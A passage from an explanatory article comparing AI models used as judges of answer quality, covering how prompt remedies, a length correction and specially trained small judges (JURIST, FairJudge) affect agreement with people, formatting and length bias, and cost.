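| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |

Flash's gain from the combined remedy shrinks from 7.5 points to 1.0. The remedy that raised Llama's score by 4.5 points on MT-Bench lowers it by 13 here. The swap lowers every judge's score because each tie it creates counts as a mistake.

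The ranking also reverses: Claude's best result is 87.0% and Flash's is 83.0%. Claude's lead is only eight pairs out of 200, so it is not much firmer than Flash's lead on MT-Bench. The results are a more reliable guide to choosing a remedy. Reasoning alone needs one call instead of two and gave the best or joint second-best result for every judge on LLMBar, while the combined remedy suits data in which people often see no difference. A gain that comes from ties matters little to a team that has to pick one winner, for instance to choose which draft to send.

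Soumik collected the verdicts between April and June 2025, using models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models would probably change the LLMBar results more than the MT-Bench ones, because in tests by Norman and colleagues, strong judges outperformed weak ones mainly where one answer was correct.

### The remedy left the largest bias in place

Higher agreement does not show that a judge has become less biased. Soumik tested bias separately, using pairs of answers with the same content. In 50 pairs, one version used Markdown headings, lists and bold type and the other was plain prose, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. In another 50 pairs, one version was a longer elaboration that added no new facts.

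The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer version minus the share for the other version. If there were no ties, a formatting score of 0.76 means the formatted version won 88% of the time.

| Judge | Formatting, plain | Length, plain | Length, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.14 |
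| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.28 |

The combined remedy shifted four of the five judges towards the longer answer, including both Flash and Claude, whose agreement with people rose the most. With 50 pairs per judge, chance could explain the smaller shifts, but there is no sign that the remedy reduces length bias overall.

It did little to reduce formatting bias either. The bias score went from 0.76 to 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0.40 to 0.35 for Llama and from 0.68 to 0.73 for Claude. Reasoning alone worked better, lowering the score to 0.60 for Pro and 0.49 for Claude. The analysis of how remedies affect other biases leaves out Flash, the judge with the best headline result, so we don't know whether it still strongly favoured formatted answers.

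Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be fair. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs, and they preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

This is a very small check, and one of the two raters designed the study. The two agreed on only 53% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. A third rater always picked the first answer, so Soumik excluded those responses. Still, the sampling error in the human figure is about 13 points either way, which is too small to explain the gap for the two Gemini models.

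The bias also varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the formatted version every time on maths questions, but on creative writing they scored 0.25 and zero. A team comparing two models that format their answers differently would do well to strip the formatting first, whichever judge it uses.

### Fifteen judges and one length correction

Xu and colleagues compared cheap and expensive judges using a statistical correction instead of a prompt. They built the answers from true and false statements and added elaboration at random. Fifteen judges each ranked one to ten sets of 30 answers, and the score is the share of the five best answers that end up in the top five.

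| Judge | Sets tested | Uncorrected | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 to 3 each | 1.00 | 1.00 |
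| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 5 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The correction raised the score by between 0.20 and 0.32 for the first five judges. It made little difference to the rest, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred short answers, did a little worse with it. Subtracting length bias did not help DeepSeek-Coder, because it could barely tell true statements from false ones.

For the seven judges with perfect scores, the test was too easy to show whether a correction could help. All seven seemed to favour the elaborated answers slightly, but not enough to push a flawed answer into the top five. This bias might matter if the answers were closer in quality. The samples are also small. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each ranked only one set. Among the five judges that gained most, only the results for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant.

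These conditions favour the correction, because length was unrelated to quality. Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler version, in which they ranked the answers in the ordinary way and then subtracted the effect of length from the scores. With it, the five biased judges did as well on average as with the full statistical model.

### The same cheap judge at 0.76 and 0.89

Xu and colleagues also compare costs. They report that a corrected GPT-4o-mini finds 89% of the best answers for about $0.014, while GPT-5.1 finds 93% for about $0.28. But in their table, the corrected GPT-4o-mini scores only 0.76.

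The 0.76 uses all 870 possible comparisons, which is every pair in both orders. The 0.89 comes from an algorithm that chooses which pair to compare next, concentrating on answers near the edge of the top five. It reached that score after about 200 comparisons, then fell to 0.76 as the rest were added. Xu and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen subset may keep some of the judge's errors from affecting the ranking, but they do not settle on one explanation.

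The 0.89 is therefore the peak of a curve, and a team could find that peak only if it already knew the right ranking. Running all 870 comparisons with GPT-4o-mini would cost about $0.05 and score 0.76, while GPT-5.1 found all five of the best answers for about $0.42. The figures also come from few answers. GPT-4o-mini ranked five sets, so its 0.76 means it found 19 of the 25 top answers.

The cheap judge may also need anchor labels, to check whether the correction is safe to use. Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons. A team can spread that cost by reusing the decision on similar sets:

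| Sets that share one check | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected GPT-4o-mini, cost per set | $0.154 | $0.028 | $0.015 |
| GPT-5.1, cost per set | $0.28 | $0.28 | $0.28 |

This calculation assumes the cheap judge always scores 0.89, but the check often rejects a correction that would help. The team then uses the uncorrected judge, which scored 0.56 on the full set of comparisons. If the team reuses that decision, it repeats the mistake on every set.

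GPT-4o-mini did not match GPT-5.1, but it was far cheaper in this test and may be good enough for a rough shortlist. A newer small model may be a better choice than either, since DeepSeek V4 Flash found all the best answers in its three sets without any correction.

### Gemma with a remedy against Claude Opus 4.6

The study of warnings and self-review by Yin and colleagues also allows a comparison across judges, although they did not make it. In the table below, Google's open Gemma 4 26B gets the remedy that worked best for it on each bias. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, except for position bias, where they are percentages of consistent verdicts.

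| Bias | Gemma, plain | Gemma, best remedy | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 76.4 | 91.6 | 94.0 | 98.6 |
| Position | 83.7 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 91.8 |
| Majority claims | 90.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 97.4 |
| Emotional tone | 78.9 | 82.5 | 86.4 | 90.8 |
| Citations | 51.0 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 90.6 |
| Confident wording | 92.8 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Formatting | 91.2 | 95.6 | 97.6 | 98.4 |
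| Average | 80.6 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 95.3 |

The remedies close about four fifths of the average gap between Gemma and plain Opus. With them, Gemma beats plain Opus by only two items out of about 500 on position bias and four on majority claims. Plain Opus is still 2.0 to 4.0 points better on the other five biases.

If Opus gets a remedy too, it beats Gemma on all seven. The gap is smallest for majority claims, at 1.2 points, and largest for citations, at 15.8. A warning about citations helps Gemma a great deal, but it doesn't give Gemma the knowledge to recognise a false claim without relying on the citation.

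OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the middle model of the three, did better. With its best remedies it averages 91.4, which matches Opus with no remedies. It does better than Opus on length, tone and citations and worse on the other four.

These comparisons slightly overstate how well the corrected judges perform, because they use the best remedy for each bias, which can be identified only from the results. With self-review for every bias, Gemma's average falls from 89.3 to 87.9. Yin and colleagues did not measure cost or delay per verdict, so we can't tell which judge offers better value. According to the table, though, a team whose answers contain doubtful citations would gain more from warning Opus than from replacing it with a corrected Gemma.

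### A small judge trained to pick working code

A team can also train a small judge for one task. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for programming in *JURIST*, training a judge with 1.7 billion parameters to choose the best of several candidate programs. Unit tests, which run a program and check its output, show whether each choice was right, so the training needs no human labels.

Most of the available training problems are older and easier than the ones the judge will face. Qin and colleagues therefore set aside a small group of recent problems with candidates from stronger models. As the judge trains on the older examples, the method keeps adjusting their weights, giving more weight to examples that also improve the judge's results on the recent problems.

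The weighting worked better than simply adding the recent problems to the training data. Over ten runs, the judge's choices passed the tests on 84.7% of new problems with the weighting, 83.4% after training on the older examples alone and 82.8% after training on a mix of both groups.

The comparison with Claude uses 131 newer problems from LiveCodeBench, with four candidate programs for each. The judges either compared the candidates two at a time and added up the votes, or read all four at once:

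| Judge | All 131 problems | 61 hard problems | Cost of judging all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 76.0% | 54.9% | – |
| JURIST, in pairs | 84.7% | 73.8% | $0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all at once | 83.2% | 70.5% | $10.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all at once | 84.7% | 72.1% | $31.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, in pairs | 85.5% | 72.1% | $62.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, in pairs | 86.3% | 73.8% | $106.48 |
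| Perfect judge | 87.0% | 75.4% | – |

Qin and colleagues emphasise that JURIST matched Sonnet on hard problems at 1/463 of the cost, but that ratio uses the most expensive way of running Sonnet. When Sonnet read all four programs at once, it matched JURIST overall for $31.19, 136 times JURIST's cost.

The judge's choice also affects accuracy on only 31 of the 131 problems, because every candidate passes the tests on 83 and none does on 17. JURIST chose a working program on 28 of the 31, Sonnet on 28 or 30 and Haiku on 26 or 29. JURIST's 73.8% on hard problems came from a single run, and its average over ten runs was 71.6%. The results support calling the small judge competitive, but they don't establish that it equals Sonnet.

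Even so, the difference in price is large. Training took 16 hours on two A100 graphics processors, which costs about $64 at the rental price used in the paper. Training would pay for itself after about two rounds of judging this test set if the alternative were letting Sonnet read all the candidates at once, or about six if it were Haiku. This estimate leaves out the cost of generating the training programs and of keeping a processor idle between jobs.

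Training also made the judge faster. It wrote about 1,200 tokens per comparison, while the same model without training wrote 5,700. Judging the whole set took 7 minutes on one A100 instead of 42. Qin and colleagues give no equivalent times for Claude.

JURIST judged programs from four models, including two whose programs appeared in its training data only in the small recent group. On average across the four, the programs it chose passed on 58.0% of problems, compared with 55.6% for a general judge with 16 billion parameters. On a second programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, the method beat the best rival by 35.9% to 35.2%, or about one problem. The researchers first trained on other tasks from that benchmark, so this result is evidence that the method can be repeated, but not strong evidence of how well one trained judge handles unfamiliar work.

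A team can copy the recipe only where a computer can check the answers, as with code and some maths. A team that already has tests for the new problems can run them and doesn't need a judge. Choosing working programs more often doesn't show that JURIST is free of position or length bias.

### A small judge trained for general use

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, aimed for a judge that works on ordinary questions. They trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters in three stages:

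1. The model learned to follow written criteria by imitating example judgments.
2. It learned to prefer sound judgments over biased ones, in examples that varied the order, length and formatting of the answers.
3. It earned rewards for reaching compatible results when it scored answers singly and when it compared them in pairs.

The largest version agreed with human labels on the PandaLM test set more often than much larger general models did. Its advantage was smaller on RewardBench:

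| Judge | PandaLM | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| FairJudge 8B | 76.8% | 84.8% |
| The same model before training | 69.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 64.8% | 83.3% |

FairJudge's training added 7.2 points on PandaLM but only 2.7 on RewardBench. Its smaller versions scored 71.5% and 69.3% on PandaLM, below the 72.8% of Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary model from 2024. None of the comparisons includes a current frontier judge, so they don't show whether FairJudge could replace one.

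Yang and colleagues also don't show how much bias the training removed, because they report agreement and consistency but no separate flip rate or length bias. Leaving out the stage meant to reduce bias lowered agreement on PandaLM by 1.1 points. After training, single scores and pairwise verdicts were compatible on 65.5% of items, up from 60.6%, but still conflicted on about a third. The preferred judgments in the second stage came from a stronger model, whose biases FairJudge may have inherited.

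FairJudge's clearest advantage is speed. On a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, the 8-billion-parameter version judged 1,000 items in 16 minutes and 52 seconds with written reasoning, and in 1 minute and 19 seconds when it gave only its verdict. Yang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as marginal, but they give no accuracy figures alongside the timings. A team that wants the fast version would need to measure how well its verdicts agree with the team's own labels on a sample of answers.
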